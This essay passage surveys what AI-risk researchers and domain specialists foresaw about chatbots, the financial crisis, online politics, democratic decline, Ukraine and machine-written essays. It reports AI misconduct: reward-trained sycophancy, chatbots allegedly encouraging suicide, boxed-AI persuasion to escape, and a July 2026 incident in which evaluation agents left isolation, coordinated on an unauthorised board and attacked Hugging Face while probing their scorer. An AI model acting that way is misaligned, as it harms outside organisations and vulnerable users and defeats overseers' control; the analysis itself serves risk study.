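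Bostrom came closest to discussing a chatbot in a 2014 interview with Alice Robb of *The New Republic*. She asked whether the world would ever look like *Her*, a film in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Bostrom found the film entertaining but poor futurism, because its AI systems seemed smarter than people yet "did nothing other than being a kind of conversational partner". He said real systems that capable would do all the legal work, journalism and medicine, since employers would simply copy them. He called the absence of mass unemployment a big blind spot in the film.

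His reasoning holds for the system in the film, which is smarter than a person. But it suggests he expected convincing conversation and professional competence to arrive together. In fact, millions of people were confiding in chatbots while law firms were still finding made-up court cases in chatbots' answers.

### What arrived

| | Common picture around 2014 | ChatGPT and its successors |
|---|---|---|
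| Source of ability | General reasoning, applied to a goal from its programmers | Prediction of an enormous amount of human writing |
| Manner | Alien and literal-minded | Conversational and often human-like |
| Ability | A short period near human level, then far above it | Years of public use below superhuman level, with very uneven skills |
| Access | A few operators, perhaps with the system sealed off | Anyone with a phone or a browser |

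A language model is first trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, not to pursue a goal like making paperclips. Training reduces the penalty −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that actually came next. A probability of one in four gives a penalty of 2 bits, and one in two gives 1 bit. Over trillions of words, the model can reduce the penalty further only by learning facts, styles of argument and what people tend to want. It therefore learns a good deal about human preferences before anyone asks it to do anything.

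The long period of public use was probably the bigger surprise. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a LessWrong post, admits to not having foreseen a "ChatGPT moment", in which people who had ignored AI suddenly saw where it was heading. It also admits to not having expected companies to connect early general systems to the internet for profit. People had earlier spent much effort debating whether a superhuman AI could talk its way out of a sealed computer. The post argues that if researchers had pictured a gradual commercial release, they could have started sooner on safety tests that would trigger an industry-wide slowdown.

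Some researchers did foresee that an advanced AI's owners might release it themselves. Kaj Sotala, who had written about AI risk for years, replied that in 2015 he and Roman Yampolskiy had discussed the financial incentives for such releases. In 2018 he drew a diagram in which escape was only one way for an AI to get out, and was irrelevant if its owners released it anyway. Another commenter complained that Sotala had hidden this in chapter 22 of a book. A third thought people had missed how useful mediocre AI would be. Its art might be worse than a typical artist's, but there would be far more of it because each piece would cost pennies.

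Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) applies Bostrom's categories to the new products, classing ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's "custom GPTs", which can trigger actions in other software, as genies. The labels adequately describe how people use them, but they aren't evidence that Bostrom predicted these products. His oracle was a superintelligence that a few careful operators would put questions to, and he worried about what it might do to those operators.

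### Who came close

Question-answering AI had its own small literature. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined how to contain and use an oracle, including the danger that it would manipulate its questioners. That year Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, criticised Yudkowsky's organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He proposed instead a *tool* that would work out which action best achieves an aim and explain the result to a person, without acting on it. Google Maps, for example, shows a route but does not drive the car. People mostly used ChatGPT in this way at first. However, Karnofsky's tool would have shown its calculations, whereas even a chatbot's developers can't fully inspect how it produces its advice.

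Paul Christiano came closer to predicting the technology. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), he argued that developers might reach human-level AI with methods much like existing ones, without any deep new insight into intelligence, and that safety researchers should therefore work on those methods. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Oxford institute, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than a single all-powerful agent. He also suggested that systems could learn from large bodies of text what people would approve of. But he expected many specialised systems, whereas one language model can translate, write code and give relationship advice.

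In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen took GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, as strong evidence that larger networks with more data would keep gaining abilities that nobody had programmed into them. By then, anybody could at least have considered that a chatbot might become widely used. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* says this became foreseeable somewhere between GPT-2, in 2019, and GPT-3.

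People from the field also helped to develop chatbots. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simple agents on human judgments of which behaviour was better. OpenAI later used this method to turn its text predictors into assistants. In December 2021, staff at Anthropic, an AI company with many links to effective altruism, published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which described a chat assistant they had built partly for safety research. Some safety researchers therefore knew chatbots well a year before ChatGPT, although they may not have expected the public to adopt them so quickly.

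Most researchers seem to have expected advanced AI to resemble whichever system was doing well at the time. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven roughly agreed that the first human-level AI would be a scaled-up language model with some changes, and four roughly disagreed. Daniel Filan, one of the experts, recalled that many people had once expected human-level AI to resemble AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and wondered whether everyone was now making the same mistake. The sample included nobody from MIRI, whose staff were unavailable.

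In late 2023, Bostrom told Florence Read of UnHerd that it was "quite striking" how radically public discussion of AI had changed within a year, which he attributed mainly to people seeing the technology improve for themselves. Futurism also quotes him as "quite impressed by the speed of developments". He did not say in either remark that AI's arrival as a chatbot surprised him.

### The dispute over human values

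Language models' ability to understand ordinary wishes started an argument about whether the field had also been wrong about the danger. The argument goes back to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have a device called an Outcome Pump that makes wishes come true. You wish for her to be far from the centre of the building, and the device grants the wish by throwing her out of it. You also wanted her safe and unhurt, but you didn't say so, and a complete list of what you wanted would be very long.

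Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguished two ways a machine can fail you: your instructions may not capture what you want, or the machine may not be motivated to follow them. He thought MIRI's researchers had expected both problems to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for instance, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4 would obviously not make that kind of mistake if you asked it for a rescue plan, and Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think AI alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

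Barnett said that GPT-4 judges outcomes about as well as an average person and usually does what its users mean. It also gives its judgments openly, so a developer could ask it whether a planned action is good and use the answer to guide another system. He took this as evidence that the first problem is easier than MIRI had said. He stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of believing that advanced AI would fail to understand people, but many readers thought he was, and he later blamed his own careless wording.

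Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that at any time since 1997 he would have expected a superintelligence to know everything relevant about human wishes. His essay was about how much information has to get into a machine's *preferences*. He put the amount at perhaps 13,333 bits, as a stand-in for any figure between a hundred and a billion. Getting the same information into the machine's *beliefs* is a separate task, and a machine can succeed at it without caring about anybody.

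Critics in the same discussion answered that instruction-trained models largely do what users want, as well as understanding it. One added that, on the older view, an AI able to understand human values would already be clever enough to kill everyone, so nobody could safely use its understanding to train it. The commenter argued that understanding has instead come before that level of capability, so developers can now use it in training, but accepted that a model might meet the training goal through deception as well as through real concern.

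Yudkowsky seems right about what he had claimed. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* isn't about a machine that misreads people, and the Outcome Pump it describes isn't an AI. But that misreading of the worry was widespread. In December 2022, Quanta Magazine described it as one about "machines' inability to discern what we really want them to do". In one of the magazine's examples, a man rewarded his robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it when its front bumper hit something, so it drove backwards.

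Barnett and his allies have a stronger case about timing. He quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI as admitting that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted language skills like those of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. He also cites a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky approved of a comment that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bostrom's remark about *Her* contains the same error. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both expected fluent language near the end of AI's development, but it came years before systems could do most professional work.

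### Emotional dependence, delusions and suicide

*Her* was mainly about emotional attachment to an AI, which Bostrom passed over in the interview. Joseph Weizenbaum had worried about such attachment long before. His program ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed that they confided in it. Wilks credits him with warning of its dangers in 1976.

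In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress. With the 800 million weekly users it claimed that month, the percentages come to large numbers of people:

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
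| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. About 5 per cent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in any year, so a service this popular will receive messages from many of them, and it may help some of them. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

Plaintiffs have claimed in court that chatbots caused suicides and delusions. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. Seven more suits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions that users allegedly developed in long conversations. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots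 with invented personalities, agreed to settle several families' claims, though the settlements don't establish that a chatbot caused a death.

There is a plausible mechanism, though. Developers train assistants on human ratings, and people like agreement. Suppose that raters choose a reply that agrees with them over an equally good one that doesn't 55 times in 100. In the usual model of such ratings, the agreeable reply earns an extra reward of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

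exp(0.2 / β),

where β measures how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, and a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88 per cent of the time. I.e. a slight human weakness becomes a strong habit in the machine. (The numbers are invented, and developers try to correct for the effect.) In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

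A machine that maximises approval when its makers wanted it to be helpful is a mild version of the badly chosen goal that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about. But the field had mostly applied their theory to the end of the world, and had said little about how such a machine might affect a lonely teenager. When Bostrom told Read in late 2023 that AI companions might be "very compelling and addictive", companion apps already had millions of users.

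### Persuasion

Researchers had thought more about persuasion than about dependence. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in two text conversations and persuaded both volunteer guards to let him out. *Superintelligence* lists social manipulation among the abilities that could give an AI decisive power. In these scenarios the AI talks to its keepers in order to escape, whereas experiments in the 2020s measure whether chatbots can change the minds of members of the public.

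Conversational AI can persuade people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as half, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

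Study participants have already agreed to have the conversation, but a persuader in ordinary life has to get people's attention first. This is easier for chatbots than for canvassers, since hundreds of millions of people choose to open one every week. For existential risk, persuasion matters most through politics. It could worsen the distrust that Seger and her co-authors studied before ChatGPT, or help an elected leader entrench himself.

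### The agents of 2026

By 2026 the main AI companies were selling *agents*, which carry out tasks as well as converse. A developer makes an agent by running a language model in a loop. The model proposes a step, other software carries it out with a browser or a command line, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. Gwern had predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that people would build agents even if AIs that only give advice were safer, because agents are more useful.

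In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the attack the next month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

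This incident is much closer to the older picture. AI systems got out of a supposedly sealed environment, cooperated without permission and attacked an outside organisation in pursuit of something their developers hadn't asked for. *Superintelligence* lists hacking alongside social manipulation. The LessWrong post had raised the possibility that sealing AI off had become irrelevant now that companies connect their models to the internet, but that looks premature after July.

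The agents were still not paperclip maximisers. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, an odd and limited aim. There were also hundreds of them, whereas Bostrom's main story has only one. They left a long written record that investigators could read.

The incident is also relevant to the values dispute. If you had asked one of these systems whether it is acceptable to break into another company's computers, it would very probably have said no. That supports Yudkowsky's distinction between what a machine knows and what it acts on. In 2024, one of his critics had asked whether he would change his mind if an AI could pursue goals for months, did as people intended without blatant disobedience, and let them shut it down. The July agents did not meet that standard. But language models still carry out an enormous number of ordinary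 requests as their users intend, so the incident doesn't revive the idea of a machine that follows every instruction literally, with disastrous results.

### A miss or an early stage

Bostrom's defenders can now argue that the chatbot was a stage on the way to what he described. The argument has considerable merit, because he was writing about superintelligence and ChatGPT in 2022 was nowhere near it. If agents keep improving, the years when AI only held conversations may look like a short early phase.

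The early chatbot years brought AI to the attention of voters and governments and drew vast sums into the industry. They also let safety researchers experiment on real systems while those systems were fairly weak. Some of these effects probably lower existential risk and others raise it, and nobody knows which are larger. If existential-risk researchers had expected this period, they could have prepared for it, for example by having proposals for regulation ready when politicians suddenly wanted them.

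Before about 2019, existential-risk researchers had not foreseen the chatbot's combination of features, although Karnofsky, Christiano, Drexler and others had each described a part. That was no longer true after GPT-3, when some people in the field were building chat assistants themselves. The early error was mostly technical: researchers misjudged the order in which machines would gain abilities. Surveys suggest that many machine-learning researchers misjudged the pace too. The techno-utopian ethics and narrow membership that Cremer and Kemp criticized don't explain the field's early error.

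Researchers have a better excuse for missing the harm to users. Dependence, delusions and suicides are terrible for the people affected but don't threaten humanity's future, so Bostrom's definition of existential risk gave researchers no reason to look for them. Earlier attention might have made more difference here than in any of the other cases, because people who came from the field or shared its concerns worked inside the AI companies. OpenAI didn't say it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models until October 2025, almost three years after it released ChatGPT.

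## What specialists in each domain had said beforehand

Critics and defenders of existential-risk research both rely on claims about what specialists knew before each disruption. In each subject, the view of most specialists matters as well as who gave the clearest warning.

### Economists and the financial crisis

The best-known warning came from Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). On 27 August 2005, he spoke to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, at a meeting about Alan Greenspan's chairmanship of the Federal Reserve.

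Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, argued that fund managers are paid more for a good year than they lose in a bad one, which tempts them to take hidden *tail risks*, dangers that are rare but severe. A manager who sells guarantees against default, for example, collects premiums for years and seems to outperform his rivals until a borrower defaults. Managers also copy each other, because one who fails along with everyone else can blame the crash and find another job. Banks had sold many of their mortgages but usually kept the first losses. They also relied more on being able to trade, so in a panic they might be unable to lend just when markets needed them to. Rajan thought all this might create "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", but he gave no date.

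Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same morning. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), he argued that the new instruments let investors choose their risks and so made the system better at absorbing shocks. He pointed out that output and inflation had varied much less for twenty years, and that the fall in share prices of 2001–03 hadn't stopped lending. Japan, which still relied on traditional banks, had suffered the worst financial troubles of any rich country. But he acknowledged that people might overestimate the economy's stability.

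Twenty calm years are weaker evidence of low risk than he implied. The chance of twenty years without a crisis is 82 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 54 per cent if it is 3 per cent. Someone who had thought the two risks equally plausible should afterwards favour the lower one by only about 3 to 2.

Claudio Borio and William White had given another reason for doubt at the same meeting two years earlier. They worked for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. In *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004), they showed that Japan, three Nordic countries and several East Asian economies had grown fast and steadily for long periods just before their banking crises. They argued that when financial markets are free and central banks react only to inflation, debts and asset prices can climb together for years until they collapse. But they presented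 this as a reasonable interpretation that deserved further study, and didn't forecast a crash.

Few of their colleagues acted on these warnings. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) found that the Fund gave few clear warnings between 2004 and 2007. The Fund praised America's light regulation and recommended it to other rich countries. Nobody there followed up on Rajan's speech. Most staff who explained this to the evaluators said the danger had seemed improbable, while some thought colleagues had resented his intrusion on their territory. The Fund did warn loudly about a different crisis, in which investors would rush to sell dollars, but in the actual crisis investors bought dollars for safety.

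By mid-2006, American newspapers and magazines were full of stories about a housing bubble, but few people expected a fall in house prices to bring down large banks. In April that year, the IMF wrote that a slower housing market was likely to have a limited effect on the financial sector, because so few borrowers had defaulted in the past.

In *No One Saw This Coming* (2009), Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, identified twelve people who had predicted the financial crisis, including Nouriel Roubini of New York University and Robert Shiller of Yale. He included only people who explained their reasoning, linked a fall in property prices to a recession, made the prediction themselves in public and gave some idea of when. He wanted to exclude "stopped clocks", forecasters who always expect a crash and are bound to be right eventually. He thought the twelve were not just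 lucky, because they shared a method of tracking debts and who owed them, which standard economic models left out.

His rules don't fully solve the problem, because he searched for successes and didn't count people who watched debt just as closely and were wrong. Some of the twelve were also very early. Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, predicted in September 2001 that the housing bubble would burst and cause a deep recession. Dean Baker, a Washington economist, sold his flat in May 2004, about two years before American house prices peaked. Stephen Keen wrote in December 2006 that Australia might already be in recession, but it got through the crisis without two successive quarters of falling output, the usual definition of a recession.

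Bezemer's rules also required forecasters to predict a recession, but not a banking collapse. Baker and Wynne Godley, another of the twelve, mostly argued that households would borrow and spend less. Rajan and Borio had written about markets seizing up, which is closer to what happened in September 2008, but Bezemer excluded both because they gave no timing.

In November 2008 the Queen asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, answered for the British Academy that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. They mentioned repeated warnings from the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, and blamed "a failure of the collective imagination" about the system as a whole. Other economists wrote to the Queen to disagree.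 Progressive Economics' *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) blames a profession that had become arrogant and closed-minded, and Hodgson, in *Letter to the Queen*, calls the Academy's answer inadequate.

A well-placed minority in finance had therefore warned of the crisis. To explain the majority's mistake, the IMF's evaluators cited groupthink and a culture that discouraged dissent, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp say about existential-risk researchers. But the Fund's economists didn't share those researchers' ethics or donors, so a closed profession can evidently miss a crisis in its own subject even when its members aren't techno-utopians.

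### Media scholars and the internet

The main warnings about online politics began before Facebook existed. In *Republic.com* (2001), Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that people who can choose all their own news will hear mostly from those who agree with them. He drew on experiments in which like-minded groups discussed an issue and ended up with more extreme opinions than they started with. He thought democracy needs citizens to come across views they didn't ask for.

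Ten years later the campaigner Eli Pariser raised this worry about software rather than people's own choices. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described how posts by his conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed because he clicked on them less often. The same year, the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov warned in *The Net Delusion* that dictators could use the internet to spy on their subjects, distract them and spread propaganda.

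Morozov's book came out at an unlucky time, in January 2011, the month mass protests forced Tunisia's dictator to flee. Egypt's dictator fell in February. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who had run one of the Egyptian protesters' main Facebook pages, told CNN that to liberate a society you only had to give it the internet. Many Western journalists and officials thought much the same. By 2015, the army was back in power in Egypt, and Ghonim was telling audiences he had been wrong.

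Sunstein and Pariser were a minority too, but they were only partly right. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied Americans' browsing and reported in 2011 that online news audiences were more politically mixed than people's own circles of neighbours, colleagues and relatives. Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, which found no measurable effect, also counts against Sunstein and Pariser. American politics did become more hostile, as Sunstein had feared, but the cause he proposed doesn't seem to explain much of the change. The mechanisms Morozov described have held up better, and many governments now use them. He was writing mostly about dictatorships, though, and the later alarm was about elections in democracies.

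Existential-risk researchers wouldn't have had to look far for these ideas. Sunstein also wrote about catastrophes, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007).

### Political scientists and democracy

Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, warned of a "democratic rollback" in *Foreign Affairs* in the spring of 2008. He wrote that the world had slipped into a democratic recession, and named Russia, Venezuela, Nigeria, Thailand, Bangladesh and the Philippines among the countries where elected government had fallen or was being stifled. He blamed corrupt states that preyed on their own citizens, and wanted foreign donors to insist on better government. The warning was clear and early, but it was about fairly new, mostly poor democracies, and his list didn't include Hungary or the United States.

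Political scientists had a reason to think rich democracies were safe. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Their finding implied that Hungary's democracy was at little risk when Orbán returned to office in 2010. But it covered only the outright end of democracy, and nobody had good data on slow decline in rich countries because there had been so few cases.

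Even Diamond's broader claim was controversial. In January 2015 the *Journal of Democracy* published his article on the democratic recession alongside one by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way that called the recession a myth. Levitsky and Way argued that people had hoped for too much after the Cold War and counted shaky autocracies as new democracies, so the later disappointment looked like a retreat. Three years later Levitsky co-wrote *How Democracies Die*, probably the best-known warning about democracy in the United States.

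Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk were among the first to say that old democracies were in danger. In July 2016, four months before Donald Trump's election, they published survey results on how important people thought it was to live in a democracy. On a scale from 1 to 10, nearly three quarters of Americans born in the 1930s chose 10, compared with about 30 per cent of those born in the 1980s.

Critics, including Erik Voeten and Pippa Norris, objected that Foa and Mounk had chosen the most dramatic way to present the data. If 70 per cent of older people answered 10 and the rest 9, and the shares were reversed among younger people, the proportion choosing 10 would fall from 70 to 30 per cent, but the average would fall only from 9.7 to 9.3. Everyone in this hypothetical case would still consider democracy important. The critics also pointed out that young people may grow more attached to democracy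 as they age.

Foa and Mounk were right that American democracy was less secure than it looked, but the threat didn't come from the young people they had worried about, since Trump's voters in 2016 were older on average than Hillary Clinton's. A minority of political scientists had warned about new democracies, but the field had no settled view on rich ones and, before 2016, little debate about them.

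### Spies and scholars on Ukraine

Few scholars of international relations predicted Russia's first attack on Ukraine. Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?* reports a poll of 905 of them from 24 to 27 February 2014. Only 14 per cent expected Russian forces to intervene, and on the 28th those forces controlled Sevastopol's airport.

They did better the second time, when they had that precedent and more than 100,000 Russian troops near the border to go on. The same polling project surveyed 362 scholars at American universities and colleges between 16 December 2021 and 27 January 2022 (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022, *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*). It asked whether Russia would use force within a year against Ukraine's military or in parts of the country where it wasn't already operating. According to Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views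 on Russia/Ukraine*, 56 per cent said yes, 20 per cent said no and 24 per cent didn't know.

The question didn't mention a full-scale invasion, as Marginal Revolution points out, so a small operation in the east would have counted. Members of the public held similar views. In *Daily Survey* (2022), a poll of 1,000 American adults in late January, 62 per cent thought Russia was at least fairly likely to invade Ukraine within two years. The longer period makes the two results hard to compare, but nothing in them suggests that academic training was a great advantage. The pollsters' article, which Common Dreams (2022) reposted, notes that President Biden had already predicted an attack, while other observers were confident that Russia was bluffing.

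American and British intelligence gave much more specific warnings than any scholar could. By late October 2021 American agencies had concluded that Russia was planning a major invasion of Ukraine, and in early November CIA director William Burns went to Moscow to warn against it. On 3 December *The Washington Post* published an American assessment that Russia might attack early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. In January the British government named a Ukrainian politician who it said was being considered by the Kremlin as a puppet leader.

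The French and German services saw the same troops but were more doubtful that Russia would invade. France's most senior general, Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* afterwards that his analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia far too much. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. The French were largely right about the cost but wrong to assume that Putin saw it the same way. The Americans correctly predicted that he would invade, but they expected Kyiv to fall within days.

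By January 2022 a majority of scholars expected some fighting, and the intelligence services disagreed about what else would happen. This gave existential-risk researchers little time, since the American evidence became public less than three months before the invasion. That evidence was also about Ukraine, not the longer decline in relations between great powers. The most useful warnings available to the field about that decline were those Nedal and Clare had brought from academic research.

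### Machine-learning researchers and the school essay

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do various tasks. About a fifth of those invited replied, 352 in all. Their median estimate for when AI could write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism check was 2026.

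OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and New York City's schools blocked it within weeks because pupils could use it to write their homework. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement US history exam, which includes essays. Machines reached this standard about six and a half years after the survey, and the median researcher had expected ten, which is a fairly good forecast by the standards of this subject.

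The survey was most useful for showing the order in which respondents expected AI to gain different abilities. The median respondent gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. Together with the forecast for essays, this implied that machines would write fluently several decades before they reached general human-level ability. As the last section described, Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected good language near the end of AI's development. Several of the survey's authors belonged to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so the field had itself helped collect better evidence about the order of events than his book *Superintelligence* contained.

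The consensus wasn't strong, though, because individual answers differed enormously, and so did answers to similar questions. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all jobs instead of all tasks, the median estimate rose from 45 years to 122, though the two events should come at nearly the same time. They also didn't ask whether hundreds of millions of people would want to talk to a machine that could write essays.

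Specialists loosely agreed about the ability itself, but expected it to arrive a few years later than it did. A small group of language specialists also warned about its effect on users. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", published in March 2021 by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, warned that readers would see meaning and intention in fluent text that had neither. Google, Gebru's employer, objected to the paper, and she left the company in a dispute over it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work.

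### Whether an outsider could have picked the right experts

| Subject and date | State of expert opinion | Public clue that favoured the warning | Public clue against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, 2005 | Warning minority | Earlier crises had followed long calm periods | Two stable decades; most senior officials disagreed |
| Social media, 2011 | Warning minority | Companies chose posts by what people clicked | Browsing data; the Arab uprisings |
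| Democracy, 2008–2016 | Minority on new democracies, neither on rich ones | Chávez had concentrated power after winning elections | No rich democracy had ever fallen |
| Ukraine, January 2022 | Majority for some use of force, divided on invasion | Troops, tanks and field hospitals near the border | The false intelligence about Iraq in 2003 |
| Machine-written essays, 2016 | Loose consensus, a few years too slow | Rapid progress in translation | Answers that changed with the wording |

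Following the majority of specialists would have worked fairly well for Ukraine and AI but failed for banks. Track records aren't a dependable guide either. Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* argued that American shares were overpriced and came out in March 2000, as the market peaked, so he deserved a hearing about houses in 2005. But Richebächer had also warned about technology stocks, and anyone who followed him out of property in 2001 missed five years of rising prices. Track records would have been misleading on Ukraine, because American and British intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, when the French and German governments were sceptical.

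Pessimists were right about the 2008 crash, but an outsider who then trusted whoever sounded gloomiest about credit would also have been misled within a few years. *New Monetary Policy Revolution* (2021), which compares the outlooks of the IMF and the BIS, recounts that "Jeremiahs" expected the central banks' huge response to the crisis to end in financial ruin without reducing unemployment. They were wrong about both.

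Reading the replies to these warnings would have helped more. Kohn's main evidence against Rajan was a long period of calm, but Borio and White had already shown that several countries were calm just before their banks failed. An attentive outsider could have noticed this in 2005 from public information. It would have shown that the best-known reply to Rajan was weak, though not that Rajan was right. The case for doubting that Russia would invade Ukraine also had a visible gap, because it depended on how Putin judged the downsides of invading and not on anything in the satellite photographs.

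In 2005 the IMF feared a flight from the dollar, while Rajan feared a freeze in credit. Either warning was reason enough for existential-risk researchers to study how a worldwide financial crisis might affect other dangers. Unlike investors, they didn't need to know which warning was right or when a crisis would come. Rajan himself called a meltdown improbable, but that was not a good reason for researchers who specialise in improbable disasters to dismiss his warning.

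## How general forecasters and official risk lists did

People who compile official lists of global risks and trends, or who compete in forecasting tournaments, also try to watch for every kind of danger at once. That makes them a closer comparison for existential-risk researchers than Rajan, who knew more about banks, or the CIA, which knew more about Putin.

### The World Economic Forum's lists

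The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting, has published a list of global risks since 2006 and ranked them since 2007. According to its *How have global risks evolved?* (2015), the 2007 edition put a collapse in asset prices among the top five risks for both likelihood and impact. That edition came out about half a year before subprime mortgage defaults picked up.

Much of what the January 2008 edition warned about was already under way, although its warnings sound even more prescient. PreventionWeb's *Global risks 2008* (2008) mentions fears that the liquidity crunch would set off an American recession within 12 months, and a call for new thinking about systemic financial risk. In Swissinfo's *Role seen for Swiss in reducing global risks* (2008), the Forum's Gareth Shepherd expected the trouble to spread to Britain and continental Europe. The crunch had begun in August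 2007, and economists later dated the start of the recession to December 2007.

The 2007 ranking deserves slightly more credit. An early World Economic Forum summary lists 23 "core" risks, and five picked at random would include any given one 22 per cent of the time. In 2007 the Forum's experts rated a breakdown of critical information infrastructure as the most likely risk, but it didn't happen. Their top five also included a hard landing for the Chinese economy, which then grew by more than 6 per cent a year for the next decade. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2009* listed 36 risks, including a major fall in the dollar, but the dollar rose over the following ten years.

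Bostrom and Cirkovic quoted one of these surveys in their 2008 book, so existential-risk researchers had seen the warning about asset prices. The warning was one of many on the list, and they had no special reason to pick it out.

By 2013 the list had grown to 50 risks, drawn from a survey of more than 1,000 people, according to Oliver Wyman's *Global Risks 2013* (2013). One was "massive digital misinformation". Computer Weekly's *Misuse of social media could wreak havoc, warns World Economic Forum* (2013) gives panic selling of shares and panic evacuations as the Forum's examples of what false rumours might cause. Adweek's *World Economic Forum Flags 'Digital Wildfires' As Risk to Global Stability* (2013) adds political unrest and the way social networks sort people into groups with similar views. The 2013 list came three years before the American election that made the subject famous and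 seven years before the Cambridge report on epistemic security.

However, misinformation wasn't in the top five that year for likelihood or impact. IRIN's *World Economic Forum report offers view of global risks* (2013) reported that economic and financial concerns came first, above all a major systemic failure. No financial failure on the scale of 2008 has happened since. Respondents did rank misinformation as the top risk for the next two years in the 2025 edition (Computer Weekly's *Davos 2025*, 2025), but by then the danger was already well known. They seem to move a danger up the list after they have lived through it. In January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, they placed infectious diseases tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood.

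### The intelligence council's reports

About every four years, the US National Intelligence Council publishes *Global Trends*, a report on the next 15 to 20 years. For the 2004 edition, the council's analysts consulted hundreds of experts on five continents about the world in 2020.

| Edition | Looked ahead to | Broadly right | Wrong, or wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2020 | Growing antagonism between the United States and China; weaker alliances and international institutions | A weak Russia; a Palestinian state; globalisation too strong to reverse |
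| 2008 | 2025 | A less dominant United States; a respiratory pandemic that might start in China | A unified Korea, or a confederation of North and South |
| 2012 | 2030 | A rising risk of war between states | China near the income at which countries often become democratic |

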